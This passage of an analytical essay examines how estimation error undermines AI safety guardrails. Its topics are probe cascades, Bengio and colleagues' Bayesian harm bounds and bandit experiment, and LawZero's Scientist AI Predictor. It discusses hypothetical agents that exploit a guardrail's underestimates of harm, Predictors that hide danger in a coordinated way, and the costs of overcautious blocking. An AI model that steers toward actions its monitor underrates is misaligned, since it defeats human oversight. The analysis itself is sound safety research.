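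Even a perfect second model can't correct a confident false negative, because it never receives the request. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe flags 870, passes 100 to the second model and confidently accepts 30. If the second model catches 90 of the 100, the cascade misses 40 requests, and it would still miss 30 if the second model caught them all. The problem is worse if the first classifier rarely gives intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which would leave a cascade almost nothing to pass on.

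The usual way of setting the lower threshold doesn't protect against this either. Kramár and colleagues start by sending every validation example to the language model, then let the probe handle the highest and lowest scores wherever this adds the least error per call avoided. If a rare kind of harmful request scores low but is missing from the validation examples, relying on the probe for it adds no measured error, so the procedure can choose a threshold that keeps such requests from reaching the language model.

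A company would need to review a very large random sample of accepted requests to find the harmful ones that its probe confidently accepted. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the probe confidently accepts 3% of those, there is one such miss in about 3.3 million requests.

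## A guardrail with exact Bayesian beliefs in a toy world

We can't tell how much of a deployed classifier's error comes from amortization, because nobody can compute the exact answers to compare it with. In a small enough artificial world, a computer can work out the posterior exactly, so any harm that gets past a guardrail has a cause other than amortization. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests four guardrails in such a world. The "oracle" is an idealised system that returns exact posterior probabilities. The paper also proves that, under strong assumptions, such a system can put an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

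### When the correct theory is in the minority

A *theory* here is a full hypothesis about how the world produces data, including how likely each action is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a set of theories to a committee whose members all explain the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the other members mostly give a danger a lower probability than the correct member does, the average of their estimates can be too low, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

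Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the first two, the probability of harm from some action is 0.001, and under the third it is 0.5. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.051, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the action.

Given the evidence, 0.051 is the correct probability of harm. Across many worlds with that same evidence, about 5% of such actions would cause harm. But the agent acts in only one of those worlds. If the third theory is true there, the action causes harm half the time, and the guardrail will keep allowing it until the evidence changes.

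Simply taking the highest estimate is also a problem because some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove two bounds that limit the search to cautious, plausible theories.

### Two upper bounds on the true risk

Write τ for a theory, τ* for the true one, D for the data so far, x for the situation and proposed action, and H = 1 for harm. The first bound, Proposition 3.3, picks the cautious theory τ̃ that maximises

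P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D),

which is its posterior probability multiplied by the harm it predicts. Once there is enough data,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. If the maximisation selects a different theory, that theory must assign harm a higher probability than the true theory does, to offset its lower posterior.

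This bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and that the true theory is among them with a prior probability above zero. The bound holds only once there is enough data, and it doesn't specify how much that is. With less data, it can fail badly. If the third theory's posterior were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its product would be 0.0005, while the first theory's would be about 0.0007. The rule would then pick the first theory and estimate the risk at 0.001, even if the true risk was 0.5.

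An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption, and the theories no longer need to be distinct. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept. If α < δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

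P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ the maximum of P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) over the theories kept,

for every action at every step.

The proof relies on the fact that 1 / P(τ* | D) never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share that offers no expected profit. If the price could multiply by 1/δ with a probability greater than δ, buying the share and waiting for that rise would be profitable on average. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory stays in the set.

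The fuse buyer gives a bad batch a prior probability of 0.1, so for δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005. By the bound, tests on a bad batch will push the buyer's posterior for "bad" below 0.005 at most 5% of the time. The most likely way for this to happen is for the first 15 fuses to hold, which has a probability of about 3.5%.

The choice of α matters a great deal. For the three theories above, with a threshold of 0.1, the rules give:

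| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior predictive | 0.051 | Allow |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.5 | Block |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | Block |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.2 | 0.001 | Allow |

With α at 0.2, the rule discards the third theory and gives a lower estimate than the plain average, so a rule designed for caution can be less cautious than simply taking the average.

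### The true theory needs a place in the prior

Both bounds fail if the prior gives the true theory no probability. Proposition 4.5 also requires a rough idea of the true theory's prior probability in order to choose α. The set it uses comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), who designed a program that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when its leading theories disagree. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that probability, but say that it has to be estimated and that they can't offer general guidance on how.

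A very broad prior is more likely to include the true theory but gives it less probability. Cohen and colleagues mention a prior over all computer programs of a certain kind, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the true theory took 1,000 bits to write down, its weight would be around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. They suggest gathering data first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which usually gives the truth much more weight.

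If the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior may never converge, however much data arrives. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only two candidate theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior never stops swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

With independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But this divergence is an average over everything the world produces, so, like a network's training loss, it gives very little weight to errors on rare inputs. The closest available theory could easily predict ordinary events slightly better than the others and miss the rare danger entirely.

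A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that checking whether the true theory is included means checking whether the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post is wrong that the guarantee has no fallback, but its main objection is sound, particularly for rare harms. Cohen and colleagues also say that assuming the true theory is included is unrealistic in many settings. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this assumption with bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what might go wrong, but leave this as an open problem.

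### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. The version Bengio and colleagues used has ten actions, each with ten random yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no entries determines which features earn reward. An action's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each actual reward is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

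If a reward exceeds the best action's average reward, the bandit explodes, killing the agent and ending the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. The best action therefore has a 50% chance of killing the agent each time it is chosen. The agent favours actions that it expects to give high rewards, which also tend to be the dangerous ones.

There are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. The agent starts by considering them equally likely and updates their probabilities exactly after each reward. At every step, a guardrail removes the actions whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold C. If it removes all ten, the episode ends. The guardrails differ in how they make the estimate:

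| Guardrail | Estimate | Estimate before the first step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | Probability under the true list | The true probability |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all lists | Plain average over 1,024 lists |
| Proposition 3.3 | Probability under the cautious list | Highest among all 1,024 lists |
| Proposition 4.5 | Highest among the lists kept | Highest among the first 1/α lists, up to 1,024 |

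The cheating guardrail can't exist in practice, but it shows how well a guardrail could do with perfect knowledge. The assumptions behind the Proposition 3.3 guardrail don't hold here, because the agent's choices affect its data and two hidden lists can predict the same rewards.

### Small risks over many steps

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and varied the threshold C. There were no deaths under the cheating guardrail when C was small enough, but the death rate was moderately high at C = 0.1, even though the guardrail's probabilities were exactly right. The researchers point out that if every action had a 0.1 probability of harm, the chance of death over 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

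The rules of the game make it possible to work out the risks in more detail. Average rewards are whole numbers, so the true probability of an explosion can take only a few values:

| Average reward compared with the best action | Chance of explosion per step | Chance over 25 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | Practically 100% |
| 1 lower | 16% | 99% |
| 2 lower | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 lower | 0.13% | 3.3% |
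| 4 lower | 0.003% | 0.08% |

At C = 0.1, the cheating guardrail blocks the actions in the first two rows. An agent that then kept choosing actions from the third row would die in 44% of episodes. Blocking the third-row actions as well requires a threshold below 0.023.

Extra safety reduces reward. The best of ten actions typically yields about 4 points per step, but a threshold of 0.1 limits the agent to actions that yield about 2 on average, and a threshold just below 0.023 limits it to about 1. This trade-off is unusually severe because the game defines harm as a high reward.

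The posterior predictive guardrail also had no deaths at small thresholds and some at larger ones, so plain averaging with a strict threshold was enough to prevent deaths in this game. But the prior was exactly right, since the hidden list was equally likely to be any of the 1,024, and an average over theories is well calibrated when the prior is right.

Longer deployments need much stricter thresholds. If every action carries the highest risk that the guardrail allows, keeping the total risk below 1% requires a threshold of about 1 in 2,500 over 25 actions and about 1 in 100 million over a million actions. The δ in Proposition 4.5 doesn't add up across actions, because it covers the whole run. But when the proposition's bound holds, it only keeps each action's risk below C, and those risks still add up.

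### Underestimates despite an exact posterior

For Proposition 4.5 to hold with 95% confidence in this game, α must be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. With α this small, the guardrail keeps all 1,024 lists before the first step, and nearly every high-reward action looks explosive under at least one of them. With C = 0.1, the guardrail would block most or all actions before the agent had learned anything.

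Raising α can only remove lists from the set, so for the same history it can only lower the estimate and allow more actions, but the guarantee no longer holds. At α = 0.1, the guardrail initially keeps only ten of the 1,024 equally likely lists, so the true one has about a 1% chance of being included. That chance improves as rewards come in, but 25 noisy rewards are limited evidence.

Bengio and colleagues report that with a large α, the bound overestimates harm often enough over all actions combined. But it usually underestimates harm for actions whose true probability of harm is 0.5.

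These errors are hard to see in the overall figure because the most dangerous actions are a minority. Suppose one action in ten has a true probability of 0.5, and the bound is too low for 60% of those but never for the others. The bound would then hold for 94% of all actions even though it fails for most of the dangerous ones.

The error probably runs in this direction because of a selection effect like the one in forecasts of record heat. No action has a true probability above 0.5, and the actions that reach 0.5 have unusually many paying features. A list that is wrong about such an action is more likely to underrate it than to overrate it. If the guardrail keeps only a few lists, all of them may underrate the action.

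The posterior is exact, so none of this is amortization error. A larger network or a longer MCMC run would reproduce the same underestimates. The remedies are a smaller α, which reduces reward, or more evidence, which in this game means taking more risks.

### The cost of caution

One objection to the cautious rules is that they would stop an agent from doing anything useful. This objection is strongest for new kinds of action. A theory could agree with the true one about everything so far but predict disaster the first time anyone tries something new. Past data can't lower its probability relative to the true theory. If α is small enough to keep the true theory in the set with a wide margin, the disaster theory may stay in the set too, and the guardrail would then block every new action, including harmless ones.

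Sometimes we would want this caution. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which harm means that something bad happened with one in which it means that the records show something bad. The two give the same estimates as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't show which is right. Their estimates differ for an action that disables the recording system. A guardrail that keeps both theories uses the more alarming estimate and can block the action.

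*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a general version of this result. Its agent plans for the worst case among its most probable models of the world. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause a type of event that has not happened before, even if its designers never described that event. The event must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent, and one of those models must have the true dynamics.

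Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest using a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that demonstrates harmless behaviour. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent can let the mentor choose an action. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They give no estimate of how long this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

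In a more concrete example, the imitation program of Cohen and colleagues recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The program considers about half a million theories of how a human agent makes these choices, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Such extreme caution was practical because the same three clients kept returning, so each answer helped with later choices.

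A mentor would probably help less with rare, high-stakes decisions, because the agent would have few demonstrations to learn from and the mentor may not know what is safe either. In the bandit, a mentor could at least keep an episode going when the guardrail blocks every action.

### Where amortization would come in

Adding up 1,024 possibilities is easy, but 100 yes-or-no features would give about 10³⁰, and theories of the real world are far more complicated. In a blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes amortized inference as a plausible way to make the calculations practical. One network would estimate the posterior. The search for a cautious theory could also use a network, trained to sample the highest-scoring theories most often. Bengio and colleagues suggest that MCMC could support both tasks.

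Bengio argues that this approach could become safer as computing power grows, because the estimates can converge to the exact posterior without unlimited data. But convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size is accurate about improbable theories.

The cautious rules depend heavily on those theories. Bengio and colleagues warn that the set in Proposition 4.5 is much harder to approximate than the posterior. One reason is that leaving out a theory with a probability of 0.001 changes the average by at most about 0.001, but it can change the maximum from 0.5 to almost zero.

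The three theories from earlier show how small an error can cause this. Suppose a network assigns them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The KL divergence is only 0.034 nats, and the posterior predictive falls from 0.051 to 0.021. But with α at 0.05, the third theory drops out of the set, and the cautious estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

As with importance sampling, random draws can easily miss an improbable theory. It takes about 92,000 draws to have a 99% chance of finding a theory with a probability of 0.00005, which is about the level that the bandit's 95% guarantee requires.

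The last open problem on Bengio and colleagues' list is how to correct for such errors. They also worry that an agent could learn to exploit the estimator's weaknesses by proposing actions whose harm it underestimates. The bandit experiment doesn't test this, because its agent picks actions by expected reward and never searches for ones whose harm the guardrail underestimates. In a forum post about *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the co-authors agrees that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design and proposes adding a conservative margin to the guardrail's threshold to allow for approximation error.

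## Scientist AI: a guarantee that holds for most queries

The toy world had only 1,024 theories, so a computer could average over all of them. For questions about the real world, the nonprofit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which a trained network estimates the Bayesian posterior. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems.

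Bengio and colleagues describe the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that the network's estimates will approach the exact posterior with enough training, and that training is very unlikely to produce a network that conceals danger in a coordinated way. Neither argument rules out a large error on a rare question.

### Estimating whether a statement is true

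The central network, called the *Predictor*, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model instead estimates which words are likely to come next.

The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a *communication act*, such as the fact that the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true from how well it fits the rest of the data. LawZero hopes this will keep the network from absorbing human goals and biases along with human text.

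The Predictor's target is the exact posterior, given a broad prior over causal models of the world and a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches this posterior on every query, but they don't commit to a particular formula.

The Predictor can answer in two ways. In the fast mode, the network returns an estimate in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues describe such estimates as potentially incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In the slow mode, a second network called the *Explainer* proposes other statements that could affect the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and how they would change the answer, and the system averages the results.

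Suppose an AI agent wants to restart a server, and the fast mode gives a 0.0001 probability of serious harm. The Explainer then proposes the statement "this server controls hospital ventilators". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.002, and estimates the probability of harm at 0.4 if the statement is true and 0.0001 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.002 × 0.4 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or about 0.0009, which is nine times the fast estimate.

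### Withholding answers that raise the odds of harm

To build the guardrail, designers first describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it doesn't. It then compares the *log-odds* of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of p are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The guardrail withholds the answer if

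logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α,

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and α is a threshold that the designers choose. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of harm, and an increase of 2.3 multiplies them by ten.

LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

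Log-odds suit rare harms because they measure relative change. A rule that blocked only probability increases of more than 0.01 would allow an answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 200, which is an increase of 8.5 in log-odds.

The guardrail uses the average over all hypotheses, not the cautious bounds from the toy world, so even with an exact posterior it could allow an action that is dangerous only according to an improbable but correct theory. It also treats withholding an answer as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues note that where withholding is itself risky, designers would need a separate analysis to choose the threshold.

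### What "epistemic caution" permits

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *epistemically cautious* if it is almost never confident when the exact posterior is not. For a chosen level ρ, a query is a failure if

Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ,

where Q is the estimate and P is the exact posterior probability. At ρ = 0.01, the definition gives these results:

| Exact posterior | Estimate | Failure at ρ = 0.01? |
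| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | No, because the posterior is below 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | No, because the estimate is above 0.005 |

In the second row, the estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000. It would count as a failure at any ρ between 0.00000002 and 0.0001, and the error in the third row would count as one at ρ = 0.02. The full definition requires the share of failures to approach zero at every ρ as training continues. But training has to stop at some point, and a developer who tested the finished Predictor only at ρ = 0.01 would miss both errors.

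The claim that the Predictor will become cautious depends on an assumption by Bengio and colleagues that, as training continues, an error threshold δ and the share of deployment queries with errors larger than δ both approach zero. Caution then follows because every failure at level ρ involves an error larger than ρ/2. δ has to fall below 0.005 for ρ = 0.01, and below 0.00005 for ρ = 0.0001. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much training either would take.

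The assumption weights queries by how often they arise in use, so it has the same weakness as a training loss that weights inputs by frequency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach previously untested conditions.

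Suppose the guarantee allows the Predictor to fail on one query in 1,000, and one query in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of ten million queries, 10,000 may fail and only 100 are dangerous. The Predictor could fail on every dangerous query and use up only 1% of the permitted failures. To guarantee that it fails on at most a tenth of the dangerous queries, the overall failure rate would have to be no higher than one in a million.

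The assumption does not imply that failures are more likely on dangerous queries. But in the tests of tabular networks and weather forecasts, errors grew on inputs unlike most of the training data, and dangerous queries are likely to be unusual too.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The formal result supports only the weaker claim that its confidence is justified on most queries after enough training, but a guardrail mostly needs to be right on the queries this leaves out.

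### When an error of 0.001 is large

Even if every estimate from the Predictor were within 0.001 of the exact posterior, the guardrail could still miss a serious danger. Suppose the exact probability of a catastrophe is 0.0001 if the system withholds an answer and 0.001 if it releases it. Releasing the answer therefore raises the log-odds of catastrophe by 2.3. If the Predictor returns 0.0001 in both cases, its estimates are off by at most 0.0009, but the guardrail calculates no increase and releases the answer.

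The same absolute change matters much more when the starting probability is small:

| Probability if withheld | Probability if released | Increase in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 2.40 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 6.91 |

The convergence assumption limits absolute error, but the guardrail depends on relative error. With unlimited training, this difference stops mattering because δ eventually becomes small compared with any fixed probability. In practice, rarer harms require a smaller δ.

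Very small probabilities raise another problem. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so Bengio and colleagues *clip* probabilities before converting them. They choose a small number ε, replace any probability below ε with ε, and replace any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. They don't recommend a value. The choice can determine whether the guardrail detects an increase at all:

| ε | Increase when harm rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 | Increase when harm rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 |
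| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

Clipping helps avoid unnecessary refusals. Without it, an answer that raised the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million would increase the log-probability by 6.9. The guardrail would probably block that answer, although many designers would accept the risk. Tiny errors in the estimates could also cause refusals. But if designers will tolerate only a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe, ε has to be below that, and the Predictor has to be accurate at the same scale.

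The Predictor also stores each probability with a fixed number of binary digits. With 16 digits, for example, the smallest probability above zero is about 0.000015.

### A theorem about coordinated errors

The paper's main theorem addresses a different worry, which is that training might happen to produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. This limit applies to the whole deployment, whereas α applies to each answer. They sort possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

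probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think both are small.

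C should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the designers are not allowed to select a version because of the effects of deploying it. Training therefore does not directly favor Predictors that bring about H.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot must wrongly accept 100 messages to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

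Errors with a common cause could make R much larger. If all 10,000 messages come from a kind of conversation that was rare in training, a single bad extrapolation could make every estimate too low, even without a hidden goal. If one Predictor in 100 extrapolates that way, 1% of Predictors make all the errors. Such a Predictor would still count as dangerous under the definition, so the theorem would still hold, but the bound would no longer be reassuring.

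According to an appendix to the paper, the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare weakens if the relevant errors have little effect on the loss. This is likely for queries that get little weight in training. Predictors with the same low loss must mostly agree on the heavily weighted queries, but they can give very different answers to the others.

Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise states that the argument doesn't by itself cover "one-off honest mistakes". An amortization error on a single rare query is such a mistake. The exclusion matters in LawZero's toxin example, where one false negative could be enough to give someone dangerous information.

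The theorem also measures danger against the exact posterior, which may be wrong about a hazard if the data contain too little evidence of it. Even a guardrail with exact estimates might allow too much risk in total. If α is 0.1, 70 answers could each raise the log-odds of H by just under 0.1. If these increases add up, they raise the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the total stays within A_safe.

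### Protecting against approximation error

In an appendix on finite data and infeasible calculations, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody should trust an approximate posterior. They describe their accuracy results as asymptotic, meaning they hold with enough data and computation. Until then, they rely mainly on averaging over explanations, conservative margins and abstention. Elsewhere in the paper, they add a requirement on the training queries and a cautious starting point for the network.

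The requirement on training addresses the problem of rare inputs most directly. Queries about harm must make up a minimum share of training queries, whatever their share in use. Like Kelly and colleagues' weighting of simulations, this can reduce error without biasing the estimates.

However, the minimum applies to harm queries as a group, and most of them may concern harmless answers. Suppose harm queries make up a fifth of training, and one in 100,000 of them involves a real danger. Then only two in a million training queries involve a real danger, and errors on them would still barely affect the average loss. Designers could give those queries more weight, but they would first have to identify them.

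A fixed dataset also has no recorded outcomes for future harms. The Predictor has to learn about them from past events that work the same way, and Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event has such a counterpart. The weather experiments suggest this can work if the training data contain close equivalents, such as the strong storms in other basins that FourCastNet was trained on.

Conservative margins work well for moderately small probabilities. If the error is at most 0.001, a designer can ensure that the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01 by requiring an estimate below 0.009. But if the probability of harm must be below 0.0001, the estimate would have to be below −0.0009, which is impossible, so the system would never answer. The error bound also holds only for most queries, so the margin can fail on the rest.

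Bengio and colleagues suggest that future work add an explicit estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, so that the threshold could be stricter where the error is likely to be large. This could help, but the estimator would have the same shortage of rare, dangerous examples.

Abstention requires some sign that an estimate is unreliable. The estimate itself may not provide one, because a probability of 0.00000001 looks more certain than the correct answer of 0.0001. The paper proposes a better approach, querying the Predictor for the probability that the exact posterior probability of harm is below some limit. The data and the prior determine whether it is, so an answer of 0.6 would reflect uncertainty about the calculation and be a good reason to abstain. But the same network produces both estimates, so both could be wrong and still look certain.

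Averaging over explanations could correct some of these errors, as in the hospital server example. But that correction depended on the Explainer proposing the right statement, and the Explainer is itself an amortized network that may miss unusual possibilities. If the system also randomly samples whether each statement is true, it can fail to sample an improbable statement as true, just as importance sampling can miss rare cases.

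The last safeguard is to start training with log-odds near zero, so that every estimate starts near 0.5. A false negative at 0.001 requires log-odds of about −6.9, so few untrained Predictors would make one. This may not help much by the end of training. Most answers are harmless, so the Predictor has to learn very low harm estimates for them, and its estimates for rare dangerous queries that look similar may fall as well.

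### Criticism and early evidence

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system can't work out the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions. This matters because the guardrail has to estimate what releasing an answer would cause, not just what usually happens after similar answers. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The 2026 design builds in the order of events, and its data can include the results of experiments. But for a harm that has rarely or never happened, there may be no relevant experiments. The posterior itself would then be uncertain or wrong, and approximating it more accurately wouldn't help.

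The difference between the fast and slow modes is easier to test. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checked whether seven current language models give consistent answers in the two modes. None of them was trained as a Scientist AI Predictor. In one type of problem, the model read reports from several sources, along with each source's track record, and estimated the probability of a claim directly. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. The average of the last two estimates, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless, should equal the direct answer.

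The average difference was 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, but 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. In every model, larger differences went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A guardrail could therefore withhold an answer when the modes disagree.

The slow method wasn't always more accurate. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, averaging was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. Scientist AI's training would penalise such inconsistencies, so its slow mode might do better, but these results are a reason to test whether it does.

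Potash's experiment also provides little evidence about rare harms. All the correct answers were between 0.1 and 0.9, and the calculation clipped the models' estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99. If a model had given one in 10,000 directly and one in a million by averaging, the difference would have counted as zero.

Other researchers have tested guardrails that predict consequences, although not Scientist AI itself. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving predictions more influence over an agent's actions didn't steadily improve safety. Letting the predictions constrain the agent sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the agents could complete fewer tasks. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the Scientist AI approach but recommends adding controls that are at least partly independent of the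 Predictor. This seems sensible because an independent check might catch a confident false negative that the Predictor's own safeguards miss.

LawZero has published little experimental evidence. In late November 2026, its research page listed one experiment, which found that existing language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activations but didn't test estimates of harm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

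Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Researchers could build an early version of the Predictor by fine-tuning an existing language model with the proposed objective and data, although the final Predictor would not start from one. To test the main theorem, they could train many Predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it is, because the search could miss the same rare queries that training missed.

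## What estimation error does to a safety threshold

A conservative margin on the threshold, which Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, helps only if it is as large as the estimator's errors. The margin needed depends on how wrong the estimates can be and on who chooses the actions.

### How low the trigger has to go

A guardrail's *tolerance* is easy to confuse with its *trigger*. The tolerance is the highest true probability of harm that the designers will accept from an action, and the trigger is the estimated probability of harm at which the guardrail blocks the action. The two are equal when the estimator is perfect.

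The tolerance can be set by comparing how bad the two possible errors are. If allowing a harmful action is L times as bad as needlessly blocking a harmless one, blocking has the lower expected loss whenever the odds of harm are above 1/L. When L is 999, the tolerance is a probability of 0.001. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule for releasing a whole model. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

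Now suppose the estimator can be too low by a factor of up to k. An action right at the tolerance might get an estimate k times smaller, so the guardrail needs

trigger = tolerance / k.

With the factor of 300 from the first worked example and a tolerance of 0.001, the trigger is about 0.0000033.

Such a low trigger also blocks many harmless actions. The table assumes that the error in the natural logarithm of each estimate is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the true probability.

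| True probability of harm | Blocked at 0.001 | Blocked at 0.0000033 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002% | 86% |
| 1 in a million | Practically none | 11% |

All these actions are well within the tolerance. If a service received ten million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, the lower trigger would block about 1.1 million of them and prevent about one harm a day. Most operators would probably turn off such a guardrail.

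Some estimators also can't represent numbers this small. If the network stored probabilities with only 16 binary digits, the guardrail would block every action whose estimate didn't round to zero.

A more basic problem is that k has to be a maximum, and tests of average error don't measure the maximum. The factor of 300 comes from an invented example, but in Parulekar and Liu's experiments with language models, some estimates were more than 1,000 times too low.

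Dividing by the largest possible error is excessive if such errors are rare and the actions arrive at random. Suppose that among actions with a given estimate, one in 100,000 is 300 times as dangerous as estimated and the estimate is exact for the rest. The average true probability is then only 0.3% higher than the estimate, so by the cost rule the designers should lower the trigger from 0.001 to 0.000997 and accept the occasional miss. This reasoning fails if whoever proposes the actions tends to end up with the ones that the estimator underrates.

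### An agent that picks from the underestimates

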